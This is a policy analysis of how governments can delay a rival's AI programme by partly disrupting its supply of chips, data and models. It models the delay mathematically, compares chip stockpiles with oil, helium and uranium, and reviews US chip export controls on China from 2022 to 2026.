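# Slowing an AI programme by partly disrupting its supply of chips, data and models

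## What partial disruption is and how its effect is counted

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing capacity, or compute. A company trains a leading model by processing vast amounts of text, images and code on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it needs more of them to serve the finished model to users. Few firms can make these chips, and most are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, so a small group of governments can interfere with another country's AI programme without acting inside its territory. The United States began to do so on a large scale in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

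Partial disruption lastingly reduces the quantity, quality or timeliness of a supply without stopping it entirely. A quota on chips reduces quantity, a rule that lets through only slower chips reduces quality, and a licensing office that takes six months to process each application reduces timeliness. Under total denial, nothing arrives. Destruction is a single event that removes what the target already owns but does not affect its future orders. These distinctions do not depend on whether the means are peaceful. An air force that kept knocking out a third of all new data centres would be practising partial disruption, while an embargo without leaks would be total denial even if only customs officers enforced it.

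Governments seldom cut off a programme's supply completely, and some do not try to. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from a Washington think tank, describes the goal of US export controls as raising the barriers to entry, not creating a perfect embargo. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese developers faced higher costs and more uncertainty as a result, but carried on with permitted chips and more economical models. Such pressure gives the disruptor a delay, meaning that the programme reaches a given level of compute or capability later than it otherwise would have.

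### From raw materials to running models

Chipmaking starts with very pure silicon, which manufacturers slice into discs called wafers, and with gases and minor metals that factories use up. Helium, for example, cools wafers during processing. Factories also need machines to pattern the silicon. The most complex of these prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, names only one maker of this machine, the Dutch firm ASML.

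Factories use these machines to make logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design the chips, but nearly all rely on Taiwan's TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from CNAS, another Washington think tank. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restrict its access to TSMC.

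An AI processor needs data delivered quickly, so the chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and CNAS reports that it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on one base. Packaging shortages limited AI chip production in 2023 and reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million.

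Finished chips go into servers, together with ordinary processors, storage and networking equipment, and the servers go into data centres, which need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. One AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its AI chips alone. Installation takes time, so some chips that have been sold are not yet running. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of those were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

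Outside this chain, developers also need data to train on, and they use models that already exist. If they rent a closed model over a network, its owner can cut them off. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot be recalled once it is released. A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training its own system on the model's answers, which is called distillation. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on AI models, adds that limits based on nationality are hard to enforce account by account.

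The physical supply chain produces only as much as its slowest stage allows, so a cut at one stage reduces output only if that stage is, or becomes, the slowest. TSMC's most heavily booked production lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from late that year. If TSMC had lost a fifth of those lines in early 2025, it could still have filled its orders with the rest. The same loss a year later would have cut its output by a fifth. The slowest stage can also change. According to CNAS, electric power was the most common limit on new AI capacity in 2024 and 2025, and chip production took its place in 2026. How soon a cut has an effect depends on what is lost. A country that loses chip shipments notices within months, while one that loses chipmaking tools can keep using its existing factories and falls short later, when it had planned to open new ones.

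### The instruments, from mildest to harshest

Licences and quotas are the gentlest measures. The exporting government decides who may buy, how many chips and how fast the chips may be, and it can change these terms by publishing a new rule. Fees leave buyers free to order but make each chip more expensive, so a fixed budget buys fewer. Seizure goes further, because the state takes goods on their way to the user instead of refusing to approve a sale. Customs officers can do this in port and navies can do it at sea. Stopping goods in transit is called interdiction.

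Covert sabotage damages equipment, software or training runs in a way that the target may mistake for a fault or cannot trace. It is cheap but hard to keep up. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an essay on attacks against AI programmes, notes that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure tends to work only once, because it reveals the flaw it exploited and the defender repairs it. A blockade closes a route to everyone, so a blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's AI chips, including those bound for countries with no part in the conflict. The last method is physical attack on factories or data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) observes that data centres have already become strategic targets.

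This order follows the danger of retaliation and war. It is a poor guide to how long each instrument delays the target, since a licensing rule can cause a far longer delay than a bombing raid.

### The arithmetic of delay

Epoch AI's public database, *AI chip sales*, adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity chip companies sell each quarter, measured this way, had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, when quarterly sales rose roughly sixfold.

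The model built on this finding makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a country's stock of compute (all it already has) grows at the same rate as the flow (what it adds in a given period). If a stock grows only through purchases, and those purchases rise at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. Recent figures are close to this, since in 2025 the world's stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7 times. The second assumption is that chips are never retired. Epoch AI also leaves retirements out of its totals, because old chips make up a small part of a fast-growing stock, but ageing matters more when a country buys few new chips.

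Let G be the yearly growth factor, here 2.5, and let S₀ be the stock on the day the disruption starts. Without disruption the stock after t years is S₀ × Gᵗ. Suppose the disruptor destroys a share L of the stock at the outset and from then on lets through a share f of the purchases that the target would have made. The stock is then

S(t) = S₀ × [(1 − L) + f × (Gᵗ − 1)]

The first term is what survived and the second is what the target has bought since. The delay d is the age of the undisturbed stock that S(t) matches: the target has today what it would otherwise have had d years ago. Setting S₀ × G^(t − d) equal to S(t) and solving gives

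d = t − ln(S(t)/S₀) / ln(G)

A country that starts with 100 units and faces no disruption has 250 units after one year and 625 after two. The four disruptions below are compared with those totals.

| Disruption | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 2 years | Delay after 1 year | Delay after 2 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the stock lost once, purchases unchanged | 160 | 535 | 6 months | 2 months | shrinks towards zero |
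| Purchases halved for good | 175 | 363 | 5 months | 7 months | never more than about 9 months |
| Purchases cut by 90% for good | 115 | 153 | 10 months | 18 months | never more than about 30 months |
| Growth of the stock lowered from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year | 150 | 225 | 7 months | 13 months | widens without limit |

Losing nine tenths of the stock looks like the worst of these and turns out to be the most forgiving. On the first day the target is 30 months behind. But it goes on to buy 150 units in the first year, more than everything it owned before the loss, and the missing 90 units become a smaller and smaller part of the total. With f = 1 the delay is

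d = ln[1 / (1 − L/Gᵗ)] / ln(G)

and it falls below one month by the end of the third year. The result assumes that replacements keep arriving on the old schedule. Anyone who wants destruction to last has to interfere with purchases as well. If the target loses 90% of its stock and 90% of its later purchases, it falls 30 months behind at once and stays there.

Halving purchases works the other way round, with no effect on the first day and a delay that builds up. With L = 0 the formula becomes

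d = t − ln[1 + f × (Gᵗ − 1)] / ln(G)

As the years pass, the original stock ceases to matter and the target ends up with a share f of what it would have had. The delay therefore approaches a ceiling of

ln(1/f) / ln(G)

For f = 0.5, the ceiling on the delay is about nine months, the time in which the stock doubles. A country with half the chips is one doubling behind and falls no further behind, however long the restriction lasts. For f = 0.1, the ceiling is about 30 months, but the target takes years to reach it and is 18 months behind after two years.

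The same ceiling allows quick estimates for milder measures. A 25% fee on a buyer with a fixed budget leaves f = 0.8 and eventually puts the buyer less than three months behind. A rule that allows the usual number of chips but at half the usual speed counts as f = 0.5. If a licensing office holds up every delivery by three months, the target runs exactly three months late.

Only lower growth produces a delay without a ceiling. If the stock grows by a factor g instead of G, the delay is

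d = t × [1 − ln(g)/ln(G)]

With g = 1.5, the target loses between six and seven months in every year that the restriction lasts. This assumes that the growth of the whole stock drops to 1.5 from the start, which is a demanding condition. If purchases stay at their present level and only their growth slows to 1.5 times a year, the delay after two years is about six months instead of 13. Limits on chipmaking tools are the natural way to slow growth because they prevent a country from adding factories, whereas a fixed percentage cut in chip sales leaves the growth rate unchanged.

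All these results depend on G, and estimates of G depend on the period measured. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data show total capacity growing 3.3 times a year since 2022, while a more recent item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth over the past year at 2.6 times. Halving purchases delays a programme by at most seven months if G is 3.3, but by more than 20 months if G is 1.5, because a slow-growing programme takes longer to make up the same proportion. Epoch AI's growth figures are also global, and a single country's rate can differ widely from them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of all AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so the global rate mostly reflects American growth. An analyst of a particular target needs that target's own growth rate, which is usually harder to find.

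### Why a delay in compute is not a delay in capability

A programme nine months behind in chips is not necessarily nine months behind in what its models can do, partly because the government can reallocate the chips it has. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. If a leading laboratory starts with 15% of its country's compute and the national stock is halved, the government can keep that laboratory's compute unchanged by raising its share to 30%, leaving less for everyone else. CSIS makes this point about China, arguing that national totals are misleading and that what matters is whether at least one laboratory can gather enough chips. Reallocation can add little once that laboratory already has most of the country's chips.

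The other reason is that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation, through new model designs, better training methods and cleaner data. The usual measure is effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If better methods triple what each chip achieves, a country left with a third of its chips has as much effective compute as before.

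How much algorithmic progress shortens the delay depends on its speed, which is not well known. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates ranging from three times to 60 times a year. If the supply of chips doesn't affect how fast algorithms improve, the maximum delay becomes ln(1/f) / ln(G × A), where A is the yearly gain from algorithms. At the low estimate, A = 3, halving purchases sets the programme back by at most four months instead of nine, and a 90% cut sets it back by at most 14 months instead of 30. At A = 60, the maximum delays are under two months and under six.

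But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments take chips. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went neither to running products nor to training runs, according to press reports that *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises, which leaves research as the likely main use. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this dependence. They assume that the rate of discovery rises with the compute available for experiments and falls as the easy ideas run out. After a period of adjustment, which they put at months, this gives

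growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ stands for how much extra experiments speed up discovery and β for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time. In the model, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. Applied to the cases above, this assumption removes the relief that algorithms seemed to offer. The ceilings return to nine and 30 months in the long run, since the target loses discoveries in step with chips.

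Whitfill and colleagues also looked at OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that can do them with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate, as in the case of reduced growth.

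The evidence for their model supports only the link between compute and capability at a given level of technique. It comes from comparing AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along nearly the same straight line in each family. One common slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation, and for 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The comparison does not test whether a shortage of chips slows the discovery of new techniques, which is the assumption that matters most for a disruptor.

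*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports that assumption. It attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale. If this is right, part of what analysts record as progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute, and a country short of chips would gain less from the same published methods.

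By contrast, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. He listed 36 innovations used in two well-documented open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. About half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, although some of those still required many chips for a short time.

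Barnett acknowledges that his count is biased. It includes only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, which may have used most of the computation, and later work to confirm that an idea holds at scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the total required is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a limit that would have stopped little in 2020 could stop more in 2028. On the other hand, researchers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently, and a study of a period when chips were plentiful can't show how well. AI systems now do a growing part of the research themselves, and they run on the same chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. This makes research more dependent on compute than it was when the innovations Barnett counted appeared.

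It seems safest to treat the two assumptions as ends of a range. If algorithms improve threefold a year, permanently halving purchases sets capability back by four to nine months in the long run, and a 90% cut sets it back by 14 to 30 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rougher estimate that agrees fairly well, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years.

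### What a disruptor might want the delay for

A government may disrupt a rival's AI programme to gain or keep a lead over it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the American chip controls of October 2022 as the defensive half of such a policy, meant to slow China while American companies pressed ahead. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues for tighter chip controls and action against distillation for the same reason, though Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and so has an interest in the outcome. When the aim is a lead, the rival's delay has to be measured against the disruptor's own progress, because the gap stays the same if both lose nine months.

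A government can also use restrictions as something to trade. For that purpose, being able to lift them matters as much as the damage they do, which favours licensing over bombing. *Sovereign by necessity* gives the example of the exemptions that the United States granted to trusted partners in June 2026. These restored access to advanced models for some countries but not others, which made access a reward for alignment with Washington.

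Deterrence can work without any actual delay if the threat of sabotage is believable. Under what its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states hold back from a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because each expects the others to sabotage the attempt. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that readers of the original proposal had treated as one: that states will behave this way by default, and that governments should make the arrangement more stable. The strength of the threat is limited by the delay an attack could cause. In the model of military strikes in *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years.

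Some people want to use the time gained for safety research. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which countries slow AI development by threatening to sabotage one another. They see the slower pace as a benefit and the risk of escalation as a drawback, and they prefer an internationally agreed halt. Safety research gains time only if the most advanced programme slows down, wherever it is. Restricting the country in second place widens the leader's margin, which the leader could use to be more cautious, but it does not delay when someone first builds a dangerous system unless the leader chooses to wait.

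## Why a stock of AI chips is unlike a stock of oil, helium or uranium

The delay formulas assumed that a country cut off from new chips can keep using all the chips it has. Few of the goods that governments withhold from one another can be reused this way. Oil, for example, is burned, so a country that loses its imports runs short once its reserve is gone. Chips can still run the same models a year after imports stop, but by then rival countries have more and faster chips. The shortage is relative to those rivals and starts on the first day of the cut, whereas a full oil reserve delays the effects of losing imports.

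How well a stock protects its owner depends on a few properties. The supplies that an AI programme needs differ widely in these properties from the supplies people compare them with, such as oil, helium and uranium.

| Supply | Does use consume it? | How long it keeps | How it loses value | Can its owner hide it? | What it needs in order to work | Can someone use it from abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
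| Finished AI chips | No | Years, in use or in storage | Fast, as better chips appear | Easily in a warehouse, with difficulty once thousands are running | Servers, electricity, cooling | Yes, over a network |
| Unassembled processor dies and memory | Yes, they become part of a chip | Years in dry, sealed storage | About as fast as finished chips | Easily | Each other and a packaging plant | No |
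| Chipmaking tools | No, but their parts wear | Decades, with service | Slowly | With difficulty: they are large, and their makers know the buyers | Spare parts, engineers, wafers, gases | Only by ordering chips from their owner |
| Crude oil | Yes | Decades underground | Hardly at all with age | With difficulty in bulk | A refinery | No |
| Liquid helium | Yes, unless the user recaptures it | Weeks in transit | The liquid boils away | With difficulty for long | Very cold containers | No |
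| Enriched uranium | In a reactor or a bomb, not in storage | Far longer than any government | Hardly at all | It is compact but radioactive | A reactor or a weapon design | No |
| Rare earths | Yes, apart from a little recycling | Years, as oxides | Hardly at all with age | Easily | Separation and magnet plants | No |

Crude oil is the usual model for a reserve. It keeps for decades in underground caverns, and a barrel from 1990 yields as much fuel as a new one. Rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, also store well, and years of supply fit into a warehouse. But they are of little use to a country without plants to separate them and make the magnets.

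Liquid helium boils off within weeks because no container shuts out heat completely. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* explains that it has to stay at −452°F (−269°C) in transit, and that any helium that escapes into the air is lost. Suppliers keep reserves in deep salt caverns, but these are little help to a chip factory on another continent, and some suppliers have rationed their customers during the 2026 shortage.

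Dies, the bare pieces of silicon that carry a processor's circuits, and high-bandwidth memory both keep for years in sealed storage, but neither computes anything on its own. A country with a million dies and enough memory for 600,000 chips can make only 600,000 chips, and the other 400,000 dies go out of date while it looks for more memory. Huawei stockpiled both parts before the United States tightened its rules.

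### How long a chip runs

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on the reliability of old chips. The researchers built a deliberately cheap machine from 128 used Nvidia V100s, a chip released in 2018, and ran it for a year to answer requests to language models. One V100 failed (0.8%). Five ordinary processors and two network cards also failed, bringing hardware failures to eight, or 6.25% of the number of AI chips. Another 50 incidents ended with a reset or restart. The chips had an advantage because the researchers had stress-tested them first and left out the weak ones.

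Newer chips run hotter and may fail more often. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives an annual failure rate of 9%, which it attributes to a Meta study of its Llama model. That rate may include faults that stopped a training run without permanently disabling a chip. Even if 9% of a country's chips died for good every year and it could replace none of them, it would still have 62% after five years.

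*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of a larger machine, the University of Illinois's Delta. It has 1,168 Nvidia chips, mostly of the generation before the H100. Its servers were available 99.5% of the time, or all but about seven minutes a day. Memory, the scarcest part of an AI chip, went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the hardware.

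Such interruptions affect large training jobs more than small ones, because one faulty chip can halt the work of all the others. Cui and colleagues estimate that an operator needs 5% to 20% more servers than the job itself requires. A country with normal supplies buys these extra servers, but a country that cannot buy them has to hold back some of its existing chips as spares, so its usable compute is somewhat less than the total capacity of its chips.

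France's Jean Zay supercomputer is an example of careful chip use by a public owner. Its chips do intensive work for five to six years, during which they are busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more years, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

Keeping chips in service for a long time requires access for repairs, which an owner may have to give up to hide them. Microsoft once sank a sealed data centre in the sea for two years. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule was filled with nitrogen and had no people inside. But nobody could repair the failed servers until the capsule was raised. Over a longer stay, the losses would accumulate, and the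 owner could not replace the chips with better ones.

### Falling behind

Chips fall behind much sooner than they wear out. Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in leading-edge use, from a chip's release to the last time a developer published one of the ten largest models trained on it. For the five designs it could assess from the V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. These figures are slightly too long because developers publish a model some time after training it. Buyers also rarely get a chip on the day of its release, and someone who buys a typical design a year later has less than three years of leading-edge use left.

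Growth in the total stock has a stronger effect than the age of any particular design. If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, last year's stock was 1/2.5, or 40%, of today's, so the other 60% is less than a year old. Likewise, 84% is less than two years old, and only about 6% is more than three years old. These are shares of computing power. Old chips make up a larger share of the number of chips, because each provides less computing power.

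The 60% figure depends on the growth rate. If the stock doubled each year, half of it would be under a year old, and if it grew 1.5-fold, a third would be. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

If a country's compute was growing 2.5-fold a year and it can no longer buy chips, after one year it will have 40% of the compute it would have had, and after two years 16%, even if every chip keeps working. If it began with a tenth of the world's compute and the world total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

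If the country buys no chips, it falls a full year further behind every year. Wear adds little to this delay. Permanent failures at 9% a year add about five weeks annually, and failures at 0.8% add three days. Wear matters more to a slow-growing programme. If the stock would have grown only 1.5-fold a year, the 9% failure rate adds nearly three months.

### What an old chip is worth

Investors have argued about chip lifetimes because the assumed lifetime affects reported profits. A company that spreads the cost of a chip over six years reports higher profits at first than one that spreads it over three. Cloud companies typically assumed about six years before the AI boom, according to the South China Morning Post. The Chip Letter relays a report in *The Economist* that the largest now assume four to six years, while others think two or three is more realistic. Michael Burry, an investor known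 for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reported.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, similarly told Gulf News that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. The resale prices that Cao and colleagues collected fell more slowly at first. An Nvidia A100 cost $12,000 in May 2020 and $1,900 in March 2026, a drop of 84% in almost six years. The V100 went from $10,000 to $60 in just under eight years, a loss of more than 99%. A working V100 still does the same arithmetic as when it was new, but its price fell because buyers could get something better.

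Electricity explains part of the fall. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that an operator with limited power has to choose between old chips and new ones that earn several times as much per kilowatt. If the gap is wide enough, a working old chip is no longer worth switching on. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the V100s cost about 40 times as much to run per word of output as Nvidia's B200s at Chinese electricity prices, and all 128 of them together produced about a 25th as much text as eight B200s. They did better on a model with eight billion parameters, where the whole cluster was 3.6 times as fast as a single B200. This fits the observation in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that owners move older chips to less demanding tasks instead of scrapping them.

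Rents for the H100, an older AI chip, have recently held up better than expected. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most of the market expected them to fall sharply until late 2025, as the chip's successor, Blackwell, arrived in quantity. But demand recovered, and customers booked all the capacity due to become available through August or September 2026. In China, H100 rents rose roughly 20% to 30% from October 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. Newer chips still kept their premium. Tunguz, a technology investor, found that by April 2026 a B200 cost $1.80 an hour more to rent than an H200, about the same gap as when the B200 was new.

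A disruptor who estimates a target's chip lifetimes from American balance sheets will therefore underestimate how long its stock will last. Owners retire working chips because they can buy replacements. If they can't, they will keep the old chips in service for as long as the chips run and there is power for them. The rise in Chinese chip rents is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since rents rose outside China too and TrendForce attributes the increase to surging demand.

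### Why days of cover mislead

Governments measure an oil reserve in days of cover, which is the stock divided by the country's daily consumption or imports. The International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing countries, requires its members to hold 90 days of net imports. A reserve of that size can replace all of a country's net imports for 90 days, or half of them for 180.

Computing does not use up chips, so a stock of them can only be divided by the rate of purchases. A country whose stock of 100 units is growing steadily at 2.5-fold a year is buying about 92 units a year, and dividing 100 by 92 gives roughly 400 days. If purchases stop, the country immediately starts to fall behind its earlier growth path, by one more day each day. After 13 months it still has all 100 units and carries on computing, with 37% of the chips it would otherwise have had. A planner used to oil would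 therefore be wrong to conclude that the country is safe for 13 months and in serious trouble afterwards.

A hoard of extra chips does buy time, but less of it than the same number of months' supply of oil. Let H be the hoard and S₀ the stock already in use, with G and f as in the delay formulas. The programme stays on schedule for

T = ln[1 + H / ((1 − f) × S₀)] / ln(G)

years. Suppose that a country has 100 units in use and has put aside another 60, as much as it bought in the past year. If purchases stop completely, the hoard lasts about six months, and if they halve, about ten. A year's imports of oil would last 12 months and 24, provided that consumption stayed level. To keep to its schedule for two years without any purchases, the country would need 525 units in reserve, more than five times its entire working stock.

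Unlike stored oil, AI chips go out of date while they sit in a warehouse. Apart from keeping spares, an owner with enough electricity and floor space does better to install chips at once, so hoarding them means buying early. A rush of orders before a new rule takes effect therefore raises the target's compute immediately. That advantage then shrinks as the purchases the target would otherwise have made add up.

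Chipmaking tools combine both kinds of stock, durable and consumable. A machine can produce chips for decades, but its lamps, lasers, mirrors, pumps and seals wear out, and it needs software updates and engineers who know how to keep it accurate. Days of cover is a useful measure for these parts. If a factory has six months' supply of a part that no other supplier makes, it has six months before it must stop a machine or strip one to keep the others running. A ban on parts and service therefore affects tools that the target bought years ago, unlike a ban on new sales.

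A country can keep making chips for as long as its chipmaking tools run, but without new tools its yearly output stays steady instead of growing. Suppose a country makes all its own chips, has 100 units in use and can make 60 a year with its present factories. Without new tools, it has 220 units after two years, instead of the 625 it would have had with unbroken growth. That puts it about 14 months behind, compared with 24 months for a country that gets no new chips. Better chip designs would narrow the gap, because the same tools would produce more computing power.

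### Data and model weights

Training data and the weights of a finished model (its trained parameters) hardly behave like stocks. Copying them costs almost nothing, the original owner still has them, and running a model does not wear it out. One complete copy supplies a whole country, so a disruptor cannot drain the supply or halve its flow. The disruptor can only act before the first copy gets out, because nobody can recall a released model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the weights of leading models can reach terabytes, which may make an unauthorised transfer somewhat easier to spot than the theft of a smaller file.

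But model weights and data do go out of date. A model's training data contains nothing about events after it was collected, and a better model usually replaces it within months. Web pages and software documentation also go out of date, while mathematics textbooks and old novels hardly do. A country that loses access to foreign models keeps every version it has already copied but gets none of the later ones. It also needs chips to run them, and an old stock of chips is more useful to a country that can load a good model onto it without paying to train one.

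### How far the comparison with uranium holds

People who want tight control of AI chips often compare them with nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". In January 2026, as the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such sales "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

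AI chips are most like enriched uranium in how they are produced and tracked. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) points out that both have civilian and military uses, both take large investments to produce, and officials can measure the quality of each with a number. The chip supply chain is the narrower of the two. Some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors can count chips, record serial numbers and follow shipments, much as they do with nuclear material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study of arms control by Mauricio Baker, who thinks this could make checks on AI manageable if governments prepare the methods in advance.

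Stockpiling AI chips is mostly unlike stockpiling uranium. Uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, has a half-life of 700 million years, so material enriched in 1990 is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was then. The amount needed for a bomb has not changed much either. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as its rough measure of enough for one bomb. A state that quietly saves up this much has roughly enough for a bomb, however much its rivals own. In AI, the amount of compute behind a leading model keeps rising, so a state that saves up chips at a steady pace may never catch up.

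A stock of AI chips becomes more useful for a fixed task over time, because algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a stock that is nine times too small for some dangerous capability will be large enough in two years, even if its owner buys no more chips. Stored uranium does not become more enriched over time. An old stock of chips therefore becomes more worrying if its owner has a fixed goal, but less worrying if the owner is racing for the lead.

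Sastry and colleagues expect smuggled chips to be harder to find than smuggled uranium, because chips do not give off radiation that instruments at a port can pick up. A large data centre is easier to detect than a crate of chips, though, because it draws a great deal of power and gives off heat. Chips also offer a means of control that uranium lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could build chips that check their location and shut down in the wrong country.

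Sastry and colleagues doubt that a chip is the counterpart of uranium. A chip is more like a centrifuge, because it does the processing, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. They find no nuclear parallel for the product, which is a trained model. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the nuclear material. But someone with moderate skill who downloads a model's weights can use the model without the compute that went into training it.

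Hendrycks and colleagues want inspectors to verify the disposal of obsolete AI chips, as they would for nuclear or chemical material, so that nobody quietly resells them. This would achieve little against a rival state, because chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year. It makes more sense against a small group that wants to run a downloaded model in private, because Cao and colleagues could have rebuilt their whole cluster for about $22,000 in March 2026.

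## US limits on AI chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, longer than any other government has kept up such pressure on an AI programme. It limits how powerful exported chips may be, and has lowered, raised and otherwise changed that limit several times, but it has never tried to stop the supply completely. Since 2025, the Chinese government has also held back Chinese companies' purchases of American chips, so US limits are not the only cause of China's shortage.

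### Chips built to fit the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, issued its first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes it more broadly, as a ban on any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Nvidia responded to the rule by making the A800 and H800 for China, which had slower links to other chips but did arithmetic at much the same speed. Chinese buyers could therefore still get almost as many chips, though of somewhat lower quality. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained its V3 model on H800s.

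In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says the new rule covered more chips, including those designed to fall just below the old limits. It also applied to Chinese companies' purchases abroad and to several countries in the Middle East. Nvidia responded with the H20. The H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, depending on the number format, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. But the H20 had plenty of fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. The 2023 rule thus reduced China's training power much more than its ability to run models for users.

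In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had begun to require a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. It lifted this ban in July. Chinese buyers could have lost about three months' supply of one type of chip, or less if they made up the orders afterwards.

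### The H200 quota

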